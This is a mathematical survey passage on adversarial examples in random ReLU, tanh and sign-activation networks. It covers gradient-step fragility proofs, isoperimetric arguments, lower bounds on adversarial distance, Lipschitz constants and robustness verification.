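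The proof of the converse tracks the distance between images from layer to layer in the same way, and shows that for unit inputs this distance falls below $1/(\sqrt L\,d)$. The proof needs enormous networks because it again covers all inputs with a grid. To allow for the worst possible stretching in every layer, Bartlett and colleagues use a grid of about $e^{7Ld}$ points. The last layer's random weights can then magnify some distance by a factor of order $\sqrt{Ld}$, which leaves a difference of order $1/\sqrt d$ in the output. At $d = 3{,}072$, the theorem's conditions require 29 billion layers, each with at least about $10^{279}$ neurons.

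### Between constant and polynomial depth

Bartlett and colleagues leave open how the sensitivity to small perturbations falls as depth grows from a constant to a power of $d$. The angle map suggests an answer for networks much wider than they are deep. The calculation below is in the infinite-width limit and is not a theorem from any of the papers.

With $L$ layers, the earlier factor of $1-\theta/\pi$, which compares a gradient step's effect with its effect on a linear function, appears once per layer, each time with the angle that remains there. If the step turns the input by a small angle $\theta$, the product of these factors is about

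$$\left(1+\frac{L\theta}{3\pi}\right)^{-3}.$$

The gradient is therefore reliable only over angles well below $3\pi/L$, while the attacker has to turn the input by about $1/\sqrt d$. These angles become comparable at a depth of order $\sqrt d$. In deeper networks, the slope fades before the output reaches zero. A single gradient step can change the output by at most about $1.4\sqrt d/L$ times its standard deviation, so the step fails in more than half of networks once $L$ exceeds about $2\sqrt d$. The table applies these estimates to $d = 3{,}072$.

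| Hidden layers | Angle left between two perpendicular inputs | Shortfall from linearity for a gradient step of length 1 | Networks whose sign one gradient step can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71° | 0.6% | almost all |
| 10 | 29° | 5.5% | almost all |
| 100 | 5° | 41% | about 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.5° | 96% | about 6% |

An attacker who takes many steps can do better than one who takes a single step. But a rough estimate of the output's largest fluctuation over all inputs suggests that the output keeps one sign everywhere once the depth is well above $\sqrt{d\log d}$. If so, the theorem's depth of $d^3$ is far more than necessary, and the network changes from fragile to nearly constant at a depth of around $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.

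In this limit the output flattens, but the gradient does not shrink relative to it. A very deep random network has small, steep ripples on an almost constant background. Linear extrapolation from $x$ along the gradient still predicts a sign change at a distance of about 0.67, but there is none there. *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (2024) describes the same contrast in infinitely wide ReLU networks, which low-degree polynomials approximate well in average squared error but not in norms that also measure derivatives. *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (2025) counts the points on the input sphere where the gradient along the sphere vanishes. A linear function has two, its maximum and its minimum. For infinitely wide networks, the paper identifies a single parameter of the network's spectrum that governs the expected number as depth increases. It does not derive an adversarial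 distance from this count.

The infinite-width approximation fails when depth is comparable to width. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated how random fluctuations in a layer of $n$ neurons affect the angle. On average, the logarithm of a small angle falls by about $\theta/(3\pi)+1/n$ per layer. The extra $1/n$ makes angles shrink exponentially with depth, whereas under the infinite-width map they shrink only like $1/L$. In simulations of 5,000 networks of width 256, with an initial angle of 0.1 radians, their formula matched the angles over 30 layers, but the infinite-width map did not.

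At that width and an angle of 0.018, the $1/n$ term is already twice as large as the other term. The fluctuations matter even more. By Jakub and Nica's variance formula, the angle after 30 layers typically differs between networks by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. No comparable calculation is available for worst-case moves, so we can conclude little from the estimate of $\sqrt d$ about networks whose layers are only a few hundred neurons wide.

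A network that has lost its adversarial examples in this way is not a useful classifier because it ignores its input. It may also be a bad starting point for training. Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures for one pass through the data each, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. Networks with smaller predicted angles before training tended to reach lower accuracy.

Near-constancy also depends on the activation function. An odd function, such as tanh, satisfies $\psi(-t)=-\psi(t)$. If every layer uses one and there are no biases, then $f(-x)=-f(x)$, so the output can never have the same sign everywhere. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples then exist at any depth and width. For a fully connected network with an even input dimension, a perturbation of length about 13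 is enough with probability 99%, unless the output at $x$ is exactly zero. A very deep tanh network may have a tiny output, but this does not affect the output's sign. The proof does not show how to find the perturbation.

Daniely's theorem still assumes constant depth for ReLU, as does Daniely and Mehalel's result for smooth activations. Neither covers ReLU networks with depths between a constant and $d^3$.

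## Proofs of fragility that do not count flips

Counting flips controls the gradient everywhere in a ball around the input, but a gradient step follows only one line through that ball. Montanari and Wu analyse this line directly, so their proof that one step succeeds needs no bound on the flips in the ball and no upper limit on the width. Other proofs don't use the gradient. The fragility therefore doesn't depend on the worst-case flip count, which is used in one method of proof.

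### Fixing the pattern and redrawing the rest

The gradient at $x$ is hard to analyse because the same weights determine both its terms and which neurons are on. Montanari and Wu use a technique called Gaussian conditioning. The activation pattern depends on each weight vector only through the number $g_\ell = w_\ell\cdot x$, so they split the vector into a part along $x$ and a perpendicular part:

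$$w_\ell = \frac{g_\ell}{d}\,x + w_\ell^\perp .$$

For a Gaussian vector, the two parts are independent. We can therefore draw all the $g_\ell$ first, which determines the pattern, and then draw the perpendicular parts from their original distribution. In the running example, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10{,}000$, this fixes one component of each weight vector and leaves the other 3,071 random.

Let $c_\ell$ be the output coefficient of neuron $\ell$. Montanari and Wu draw it from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/k$, instead of using $\pm1/\sqrt k$. The gradient is then

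$$\nabla f(x) = \frac1d\Big(\sum_\ell c_\ell\, g_\ell\,\psi'(g_\ell)\Big)x + \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_\ell c_\ell^2\,\psi'(g_\ell)^2}\;z ,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector with its component along $x$ removed, independent of all the $g_\ell$ and $c_\ell$. This formula is exact. For ReLU, $g\psi'(g)=\psi(g)$, so the part along the input is $f(x)\,x/d$, with a typical length of about 0.01 in the example. The Gaussian part has length 0.71.

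### What the step does to each neuron

Let $\tau$ be the sign of $f(x)$, and let the attacker move to $x' = x-\tau s\nabla f(x)$, a step of length $R = s\|\nabla f(x)\|$. The step is a weighted sum of weight vectors, so it changes neuron $\ell$'s weighted input in two ways. The neuron's own weight vector is in the sum and has length about 1, so it contributes $-\tau s\,c_\ell\psi'(g_\ell)$. The other weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to it, and together they contribute Gaussian noise:

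$$g'_\ell \approx g_\ell - \tau s\,c_\ell\,\psi'(g_\ell) - \frac{R}{\sqrt d}\,u_\ell ,$$

where the $u_\ell$ are independent standard Gaussians. Montanari and Wu derive this by conditioning a second time, on the combination of weight vectors that makes up the gradient. (They also keep track of a slight shrinking of $g_\ell$, by a fraction of order $1/d$.)

Each neuron's contribution is only of order $1/\sqrt k$, but all of them push the output towards zero, and together they change it by about $-\tau s$ times the average of $\psi'(Z)^2$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. The noise is unrelated to the signs of the $c_\ell$, so most of it cancels, leaving a change of order $1/\sqrt d$.

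The formula also gives the number of flips along a gradient step, which the angle rule could not give directly. In the example, a gradient step of length 1 flips about 65 neurons, compared with 57 for a fixed move. Flips enter the proof only through the average of $\psi'(g)\psi'(g')$, which for ReLU is the share of neurons that are on both before and after the step. About 36 of the 10,000 neurons switch off, so the average is 0.496 instead of 0.5. Montanari and Wu only need to show that this average approaches the average of $\psi'(Z)^2$ as $d$ and $k$ grow.

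Three numbers describe the changes in the weighted inputs (the shrinking, the scale of the neurons' own contributions and the scale of the noise). All three depend on the same weights as the terms of the sum, so an ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. Montanari and Wu use a uniform version, which holds for all small values of the three numbers at once. It has to cover only three dimensions whatever the width, whereas the grid of Bubeck and colleagues had to cover $2d$ dimensions (6,144 in the example) and become finer as the width grew.

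In the limit, a step of length $R$ reverses the sign with probability

$$P\left(|Z|\le R\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\,\psi'(Z)^2}{\mathbb E\,\psi(Z)^2}}\right).$$

For ReLU, the square root equals 1, which agrees with the distribution found earlier from the symmetry of the gradient.

For an odd activation such as tanh, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality says that the average of $\psi^2$ is at most the average of $\psi'^2$. Such a network is therefore at least as easy to fool along its gradient as a random linear function. With tanh, the median step is 0.62 instead of 0.67. (The values for tanh and the comparison with linear functions follow from the limit but do not appear in the paper.)

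### What the method gains and gives up

The theorem holds however fast or slowly the width tends to infinity, and its conclusion extends to the Gaussian processes that describe infinitely wide networks. The activation function must be continuous and non-constant, and its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. Near-linearity along the gradient therefore does not require a smooth activation function.

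As printed, these conditions are slightly too weak. They allow the Cantor function, a continuous staircase whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient step there is zero. The abstract requires local Lipschitz continuity, which excludes this function.

The method also works for any fixed number of layers. At each layer, the weighted inputs again change by a slight shrinking, a coordinated push and independent noise. Every width must tend to infinity, but one layer may be exponentially wider than another, which the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues did not allow.

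However, Montanari and Wu show near-linearity only along the direction of attack, so their proof doesn't limit what a cleverer attacker might achieve by moving elsewhere in the ball. Their probability guarantees are also weaker. The general theorem doesn't give the rate at which the chance of success approaches 1. A second theorem, for Lipschitz activations, bounds the chance of failure by a sum of several terms. One of them is an unspecified constant times $2M(d^{-1/4}+k^{-1/4})$, where $M$ is a bound on the activation's slope and equals 1 for ReLU. In the running example, this term is 47% for ReLU even if the constant is 1. With that constant and $d=k$, it falls to 1% only when both dimensions reach about 26 billion.

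### Proofs from the distribution of inputs

Isoperimetric proofs use the fact that, in high-dimensional space, nearly every point is close to any given set of substantial measure. The main tool of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) is the exact version of this fact for Gaussian inputs. If a set has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the points within distance $R$ of it have probability at least $\Phi(a+R)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $a$.

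Suppose a classifier outputs $+1$ on 1% of inputs. Then 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of that set, because $\Phi(-2.33)$ is 1% and $\Phi(2.33)$ is 99%. For $d = 3{,}072$, this distance is 8% of a typical input's length.

The inequality becomes an equality for half-spaces. Therefore, if a classifier gives each sign to half of the Gaussian inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of a sign change, which is the median distance for a linear function. The classifier's average adversarial distance is also no larger than that of a linear function.

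Several papers apply this idea to classification errors. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) shows that, for inputs on a sphere, the error rate of any model puts an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to classes with their own distributions on the sphere, as long as these are not too concentrated in small regions. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) covers any input space with the same geometric property, where small adversarial changes can raise a constant error rate, such as 1%, to nearly 100%.

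These theorems apply to trained networks as well as random ones, but they depend on the distribution of the inputs, which is unknown for real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) therefore estimates the concentration of real data from samples. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses a more accurate method and supports the earlier conclusion that concentration is not the sole cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability. Montanari and Wu also point out that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a single gradient step reaches one.

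### Turning random weights into a random input

Daniely uses isoperimetry without assuming anything about the inputs. Rotating the first layer's Gaussian weights in a fully connected network does not change their distribution, so a random network at a fixed input behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated input. The random weights replace the input distribution, and isoperimetry applies if the fixed network outputs each sign on a substantial share of the rotated inputs.

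Convolutional networks allow fewer rotations. Let the input have $n$ positions, each with a vector of $q$ channels. The first layer uses the same weights at every position, so Daniely applies the same rotation $U$ to every position vector, taking $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ to $(Ux_1,\dots,Ux_n)$. The rotated inputs no longer fill a whole sphere, so he uses an isoperimetric inequality for the group of rotations instead.

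His theorem for odd activations requires $q$ to be even and the first layer's weight distribution to be unchanged by rotations. The later layers can be anything, as long as their activations are odd and they are independent of the first layer. With probability at least $1-2e^{-t^2/32}$, either the output at $x$ is exactly zero, or some perturbation of relative size at most

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{q-2}}\cdot\frac{\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}}{\|x\|}$$

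changes the sign. Here $X$ is the matrix with the position vectors as columns, and $\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is its largest singular value. The second fraction is 1 if all the position vectors are parallel, and can be as small as $1/\sqrt{\min(n,q)}$ if they point in many directions.

The number $q$ must be even because negating every coordinate is a rotation only in even dimensions. Since the network is an odd function, this negation swaps the inputs with positive output and those with negative output, so neither group can make up more than half of the rotated inputs.

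The theorem needs many channels, and it doesn't apply directly to colour images because they have three, an odd number. To guarantee a perturbation below 10% of the input's length with probability 99%, the number of channels $q$ has to be about 17,000 if the position vectors are parallel. If they are as varied as possible and $n$ is at least $q$, about 130 channels are enough.

For a fully connected network, $n=1$ and $q$ is the whole input dimension, so the theorem gives the length of 13 mentioned earlier. The classical inequality on the sphere gives about 2.6 for the same probability, so most of the length of 13 comes from using the more general inequality.

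ReLU is not odd, so Daniely has to prove that both signs occur often enough. He takes about $\sqrt{\log q}$ randomly rotated copies of the input and shows that their images stay well apart through any fixed number of layers. The largest of their outputs then grows with the number of copies while its random fluctuations stay bounded, so with enough copies it is positive. By symmetry, the smallest is negative. The argument needs a very large number of channels. For $q = 3{,}072$, it uses only two copies, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer assigns opposite signs to two perpendicular inputs 40% of the time. Ten copies would require about $10^{43}$ channels.

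Daniely and Mehalel prove that a shorter distance is enough and show how to find the perturbation. For inputs with most coordinates not close to zero, they prove that one gradient step of relative size of order $1/\sqrt{nq}$ succeeds with probability at least 95%. With 1,024 positions and 64 channels, this scale is 1/256, compared with 1/64 in Daniely's theorem for typical inputs. They assume a smooth activation, a fixed depth, and a number of channels that falls by at least a constant factor per layer but stays above a constant times $\log n$.

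Their proof requires a bound on how far a convolutional layer can stretch any vector. They use a Fourier decomposition to split the layer into separate blocks of at most $2q$ dimensions, because a grid over all $nq$ input dimensions would be too large given the layer's relatively few independent weights. In the example, each block has at most 128 dimensions instead of 65,536, so a small grid for each block is enough.

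### Sign activations

A network of sign activations has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a gradient step leaves the input where it is. But such a network is still fragile. Consider the direction $v = \sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell/\sqrt k$, the universal direction from the two-layer case, whose length is about 1. A move $-\tau Rv$ shifts neuron $\ell$'s weighted input by $-\tau Ra_\ell/\sqrt k$, plus noise of size $R/\sqrt d$. The weighted input has density 0.4 near zero, and the neuron's output jumps by 2 when it crosses. On average, $a_\ell$ times that output therefore changes by $-0.8\,\tau R/\sqrt k$. Adding up the $k$ neurons and dividing by $\sqrt k$ gives

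$$f(x-\tau Rv)-f(x) \approx -\tau\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,R \approx -0.8\,\tau R .$$

The output has a standard deviation of 1, so half of all networks need a step shorter than about 0.85. In the running example, a step of length 1 flips about 66 neurons. About 53 of these flips move the output towards zero and 13 move it away. Each flip changes the output by 0.02, so the net effect of 40 flips is to move it 0.8 towards zero, with random fluctuations of about 0.16.

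This calculation is a heuristic because it treats the noise as independent of everything else. Gaussian conditioning could probably make it rigorous, but none of the papers does this. The closest theorem is Daniely's, which appears to cover these networks at any depth because the sign function is odd and the theorem does not assume continuity. With coefficients of $\pm1$ and an odd number of neurons, the output of a two-layer sign network is also almost never zero. This guarantees a nearby adversarial example when $d$ is even, but does not show that $v$ leads to one.

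In practice, people attack such networks along $v$ or a similar direction. The straight-through estimator, which *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes, treats the sign function as the identity when computing gradients. In a two-layer network, this produces exactly $v$. Other versions replace the sign function with a smoother one and weight each neuron by its slope, which favours neurons close to their threshold. The same heuristic gives the effect of these choices.

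| Direction of the move | Change in output for length $R$ | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons equally (identity) | $0.80R$ | 0.85 |
| Only neurons with weighted input between −1 and 1 (hard tanh) | $0.97R$ | 0.70 |
| Neurons weighted by the slope of tanh | $1.17R$ | 0.58 |
| Across the nearest helpful hyperplanes, $k = 10{,}000$ | not proportional to $R$ | 0.03 |

Experiments on trained networks show the same advantage for tanh. In *Efficient Exact Verification*, networks trained against attacks that used hard tanh gradients seemed accurate under those attacks, but exact verification showed that their true robustness was low. Using tanh gradients raised the attack's success rate on a small convolutional network from 19.82% to 23.25%. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, warn that some binary networks mask their gradients, which gives a false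 sense of security.

The last row of the table shows that sign networks can be far more fragile than ReLU networks. In that row, the attacker crosses only the nearest hyperplanes whose flips help. To move the output by 0.67, 34 flips are enough, and their hyperplanes are so close that a step of about 0.03 crosses them all. This attack gains little against a ReLU network, because crossing a hyperplane there barely changes the output. By another heuristic estimate, the median distance for sign networks falls like $k^{-1/4}$ until the width is of order $d^2$, where it is about $1/\sqrt d$.

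The geometry of infinitely wide networks fits this estimate. In *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) study the points on a sphere where the output takes a given value, such as the boundary between positive and negative outputs. On a sphere of dimension $D$, a smooth boundary has dimension $D-1$. For step activations, they prove that the boundary is a fractal whose dimension rises with depth. With the angle rule, their formula gives $D-1/2$ for one hidden layer and $D-1/4$ for two. The expected area of this boundary is infinite, whereas for ReLU it is finite and the same at every depth.

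## Lower bounds on the adversarial distance and certificates

A successful attack shows that the adversarial distance is at most the length of the perturbation it used. Only a lower bound can rule out a shorter adversarial perturbation. Some lower bounds hold for most random networks, while a certificate is a lower bound for one particular network and input.

### A guarantee for infinitely wide networks

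De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound in the limit of infinite width. Their networks have Gaussian weights and biases, and may combine fully connected and convolutional layers with skip connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one) and pooling (which adds up neighbouring positions). They first measure perturbations in the $\ell^1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. For a fully connected network and an input of length $\sqrt d$, the output keeps its sign within an $\ell^1$ distance of

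$$r = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{\pi d}}{12\sqrt{\log 4d}+8\log d\,\sqrt{\log 2d}+2\sqrt\pi}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Apart from logarithms, this distance grows like $\sqrt d$.

Since the outputs are jointly Gaussian in this limit, the proof can fix the output at $x$ and bound how far it varies over the ball. Dudley's theorem bounds the expected largest variation by covering the ball with smaller and smaller balls. The Borell–TIS inequality then shows that the largest variation rarely exceeds its expected value by much. The sign can therefore change only if the output at $x$ is close to zero, which has probability proportional to the radius.

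The variances of the weights and biases do not affect the bound, but pooling weakens it. If pooling reduces a 32 by 32 image to 8 by 8 positions before the first fully connected layer, the guaranteed distance is a quarter as long.

De Palma and colleagues extend the bound to other norms by comparing them with the $\ell^1$ norm. The Euclidean distance must be at least of order 1, and the $\ell^\infty$ distance, the largest change to any coordinate, at least of order $1/\sqrt d$, again up to logarithms. The table gives figures for $d = 3{,}072$, which I calculated from the formula above and the distribution of a random linear function; they are not from the paper.

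| Measure of the perturbation | Growth with $d$, up to logarithms | Distance guaranteed for half of all networks | Median for a random linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of coordinate changes ($\ell^1$) | $\sqrt d$ | 0.21 | 10 |
| Euclidean length ($\ell^2$) | constant | 0.004 | 0.67 |
| Largest coordinate change ($\ell^\infty$) | $1/\sqrt d$ | 0.00007 | 0.015 |

De Palma and colleagues attacked 200 random networks at ten random inputs each, for a range of input dimensions $d$. The median adversarial distances followed the predicted growth from about $d = 100$. The guaranteed distances are 50 to 200 times shorter than these medians, and De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp. An attack can only give an upper bound on the adversarial distance, so these experiments can't confirm the guarantee, but the best of several attacks found no distances below the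 predicted scale.

### One scale, seen from both sides

Together, this guarantee and the fragility theorems show that the Euclidean adversarial distance is of order 1. No perturbation much shorter than 1 changes the sign of a random network's output, but a well-chosen perturbation of length about 1 does. This length is large compared with the distance to the nearest hyperplane, but for $d = 3{,}072$ it is only 1.8% of the input's length, so whether we call the network robust or fragile depends on the comparison we use.

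The constants agree too, if we apply the argument directly to a Euclidean ball. In place of Dudley's theorem we can use the sharper Sudakov–Fernique inequality, which here compares the network's output with a random linear function. It shows that the largest variation over a ball of radius $R$ is on average at most $R$ times the output's standard deviation. For $d = 3{,}072$, at least half of all infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks then have no adversarial perturbation shorter than 0.65. With one hidden layer and no biases, a gradient step shows that half of them have one shorter than 0.68. So in this limit hardly any attack can improve on the gradient step. (This calculation is not in any of the papers, and it doesn't say how wide a network must be before the limit is accurate.)

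De Palma and colleagues also treat moves in a direction chosen without looking at the weights. They use Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times the output crosses zero along a line. For $d = 3{,}072$, their theorem guarantees that, with 90% probability, the sign stays the same up to a length of 3.4 along a fixed direction. An attacker who knows the weights has a 10% chance of reversing the sign with a step of 0.13. As $d$ grows, the guaranteed length for a fixed direction stays a constant fraction of the distance to the origin.

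### The largest slope anywhere

A limit on how fast the output can change also gives a lower bound on the adversarial distance. The Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ of $f$ is the largest value of $|f(x)-f(y)|/\|x-y\|$ over all pairs of distinct inputs, so the output cannot reach zero within a distance of $|f(x)|/\Lambda$ from $x$. For a ReLU network, $\Lambda$ is the largest gradient norm over all cells.

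Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, determine the Lipschitz constant of random networks with one hidden layer, up to a fixed factor. In the scaling used here, it is of order 1 with high probability, whatever the width and the distribution of the biases. They prove that it is at least 1/8.

Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant uses an argument that works for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let $v$ be the gradient the network would have if all its neurons were on, and consider the line through the origin in the direction of $v$. Far enough from the origin, the biases no longer matter, and each neuron is on at one end of the line and off at the other. (Neurons with weight vectors perpendicular to $v$ are an exception, but they don't affect the slope.) The slopes at the two ends therefore add up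 to $\|v\|$, so at least one of them is $\|v\|/2$ or more. In a random network, $v$ is the universal direction from the two-layer case and has length about 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at least about 1/2. Without biases, the gradient at a single typical input gives a stronger bound, since its length is 0.71. But the argument still works with large biases, which can switch off most neurons near a given input.

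For deeper networks, the upper bound of Geuchen and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers $L$ and slowly with the width. In their 2025 paper on Lipschitz constants, Dirksen and colleagues remove both factors for networks without biases. They prove that if the width is at least a constant times $dL^6\log(eL)$, the Lipschitz constant is, up to constant factors, $\sqrt{\log(eL)}$ times the gradient's length at a typical input. The output and the gradient at a typical input have the same order of magnitude, so this guarantees an adversarial distance of order $1/\sqrt{\log(eL)}$. For fixed depth, this lower bound is again of order 1, but now holds at finite width.

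The logarithm of the depth $L$ appears because the gradient of a deep network changes substantially once the input turns by an angle of about $1/L$. There are roughly $L^d$ input directions this far apart, so the length of the longest gradient behaves like the maximum of $L^d$ Gaussian variables, which grows like $\sqrt{d\log L}$. For networks with biases from a fixed Gaussian distribution, the upper bound has $\sqrt L+\sqrt{\log k}$ in place of $\sqrt{\log(eL)}$, where $k$ is the width of each layer.

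In the $\ell^1$ norm, a Lipschitz constant guarantees an adversarial distance of only order 1, whereas the theorem of De Palma and colleagues guarantees nearly $\sqrt d$. The Lipschitz constant depends on the worst input, and Dirksen and colleagues show that at some input a single coordinate accounts for a large share of the gradient's length. At a fixed input, the largest coordinate is only about $\sqrt{\log d/d}$ times the gradient's length. The gap is much smaller in Euclidean distance, because the gradient is hardly longer at the worst input than at a typical one.

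### Covering all activation patterns at once

The longest gradient could occur in any cell, so an upper bound on its length has to cover every activation pattern. Ten thousand neurons have $2^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{3{,}010}$, conceivable patterns. Geuchen and colleagues bound the number that can occur in a deep network by $(ek/(d+1))^{L(d+1)}$, which is about $10^{2{,}909}$ for one hidden layer of this width and $d = 3{,}072$.

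The number of activation patterns matters only through its logarithm. Once the hidden layers' weights are fixed, each pattern gives a gradient that depends linearly on the Gaussian output weights, and the largest of $M$ Gaussian variables is at most about $\sqrt{2\log M}$ standard deviations. The logarithm of the number of patterns is about $Ld\log(k/d)$, and its square root accounts for the slow growth with width in the bound for deep networks.

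One can remove the dependence on width by treating two patterns as the same if they differ in only a small share of the neurons. Geuchen and colleagues use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. Half-spaces through the origin have VC dimension $d$ regardless of the number of neurons, so the number of groups of similar patterns depends on $d$ and on how similar the patterns in a group must be, but not on $k$.

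Dirksen and colleagues achieve the same for deep networks by counting sign flips. They place a grid on the sphere of input directions and use a local version of the tessellation theorems, which guarantees that all pairs of directions closer than about $s/\sqrt{\log(1/s)}$ differ in at most a fraction $s$ of their signs. They apply it one layer at a time and show that so few flips barely change the matrix that multiplies the input at the last hidden layer, so the matrices at the grid points approximate all the others. They repeat this with finer grids and combine the results using Dudley's inequality, with the full count of activation patterns used only at the finest scales.

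### What a verifier does with activation patterns

A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for a given network and input, that no perturbation up to a chosen size changes the class. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) explains how verifiers use activation patterns. The verifier first computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's weighted input over all allowed perturbations. If both bounds are positive, the neuron is active for every allowed perturbation, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with the identity function. If both are negative, the verifier replaces the ReLU with zero. Neurons in these two cases are called stable, and a neuron with a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound is called unstable.

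For instance, suppose a first-layer neuron has a weight vector of length 1 and a weighted input of 0.3. Under perturbations of length up to 0.1, the weighted input stays between 0.2 and 0.4, so the neuron is stable. Under perturbations of length up to 0.5, it can range from −0.2 to 0.8, so the neuron is unstable.

An exact verifier splits an unstable neuron into two cases, on and off. Fixing the state of every neuron makes the network linear and the problem easy, but $m$ unstable neurons can require up to $2^m$ cases. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

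A faster method relaxes the unstable neurons. In the example, the line from an output of 0 at −0.2 to an output of 0.8 at 0.8 lies above the ReLU over the whole range, and the parallel line through the origin lies below it. The verifier allows any output between these lines, which are 0.16 apart, and then only has to solve a linear problem. But it also allows outputs that the neuron never produces, so it can fail to certify robust inputs.

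### How far simple certificates reach

The following calculations, which do not come from any of the papers, show how much of the true adversarial distance such proofs can recover for the random two-layer ReLU network with $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10{,}000$. The network's output has a median absolute value of 0.48, and its gradient has length 0.71.

The simplest certificate requires that no neuron flips, so that the network stays linear. The nearest hyperplane is about $1.25/k$ away on average, so the certified radius is about 0.0001.

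The next method bounds each neuron separately. A move of length $R$ changes each weighted input by at most about $R$. If all 5,000 active neurons changed by this amount in the most harmful direction, the output would change by up to $5{,}000R/\sqrt k = 50R$. This is less than 0.48 for $R$ up to about 0.01. The bound is pessimistic because no single move can shift all the neurons by $R$.

Relaxing only the unstable neurons does much better. There are about $0.8kR$ of them, and the parallel lines introduce an average error of $R/6$ for each. After division by $\sqrt k$, these errors add up to $13.3R^2$. The stable part is linear and contributes $0.71R$, so the total stays below 0.48 for $R$ up to 0.16.

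A Lipschitz bound gives about the same radius with less work. A ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs, so the output changes by at most $\|W\|R$. The largest singular value $\|W\|$ is about 2.8 here, which gives a radius of 0.17.

All of these fall well short of 0.67, the median length of a successful gradient step.

### Why a probable flip count is not a certificate

The earlier flip counts also cover every move in a ball, but they are not certificates. For most random draws of the weights, no move of length 1 flips more than about 1,150 neurons, but we have to examine a given network's weights to learn whether it is an exception. The bound also assumes independent Gaussian weights, which a trained network no longer has, and an input chosen without looking at the weights. Someone who chooses the input after seeing the weights can pick one right next to a sign change. Even a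 correct flip count doesn't measure how much the flipped neurons change the output.

For a given network, we can repair this by measuring each quantity instead of relying on its probable value. The bound of 1,150 used only $\|W\|$ and the distances from $x$ to the hyperplanes, and a computer can find both. When a neuron flips, the output departs from its linear approximation only by the amount that the neuron's weighted input travels beyond zero, divided by $\sqrt k$. The squared changes of all the weighted inputs add up to at most $\|W\|^2R^2$. If we distribute this total in the most harmful way among hyperplanes with typical spacing, we find

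$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla f(x)\|\,R + 0.55\,\frac{(\|W\|R)^{4/3}}{k^{1/6}}.$$

In the example, the right side is $0.71R+0.47R^{4/3}$, which stays below 0.48 for $R$ up to 0.45. This certified radius is two thirds of the distance at which the gradient attack succeeds. The table compares this certificate with the others and also includes a network with a million neurons.

| Basis of the proof | Radius for $k = 10^4$ | Radius for $k = 10^6$ |
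|---|---|---|
| No neuron flips | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Separate bound for each neuron | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Relaxation of the unstable neurons | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Largest singular value of the weight matrix | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| Gradient at $x$ and measured limit on flips | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Median length of a successful gradient step | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Wider networks are no more fragile than narrower ones, but every certificate gets weaker as the width increases because it can't fully account for how random terms cancel.

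### Training for stable neurons

Half of this network's 10,000 hyperplanes lie within 0.67 of the input, so an exact verifier could have to check $2^{5{,}000}$ cases at that radius. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues proposed reducing the number of unstable neurons during training. Their method adds the term $-\tanh(1+lu)$ to the training loss, where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's weighted input. The product $lu$ is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. Lowering the added term increases $lu$, which pushes the two bounds towards the same side of zero.

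They tested this on MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. For a network trained only on adversarial examples, with a limit of an hour per image, the verifier proved only 19% of the first 100 test images robust, taking about 50 minutes each on average. Penalising large weights and removing small ones raised this to 89% of the whole test set, with a limit of two minutes per image and an average of 12 seconds. Removing neurons that were rarely needed cut the average to 6.4 seconds. Adding the stability term raised the proven share to 94% and cut the average to 0.49 seconds. Across their experiments, this term made verification 4 to 13 times faster, so most of the improvement came from the sparser weights.

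Robustness was still hard to prove for larger perturbations and harder images. The verifier proved 81% of MNIST images robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and 20% of CIFAR-10 images robust to changes of up to 8/255.

Stability makes a network easier to verify, but not necessarily more robust. A linear function has no unstable neurons, yet in high dimension a small step can reverse its sign. Xiao and colleagues therefore combined the stability term with training on adversarial examples, which pushes the network towards robustness.

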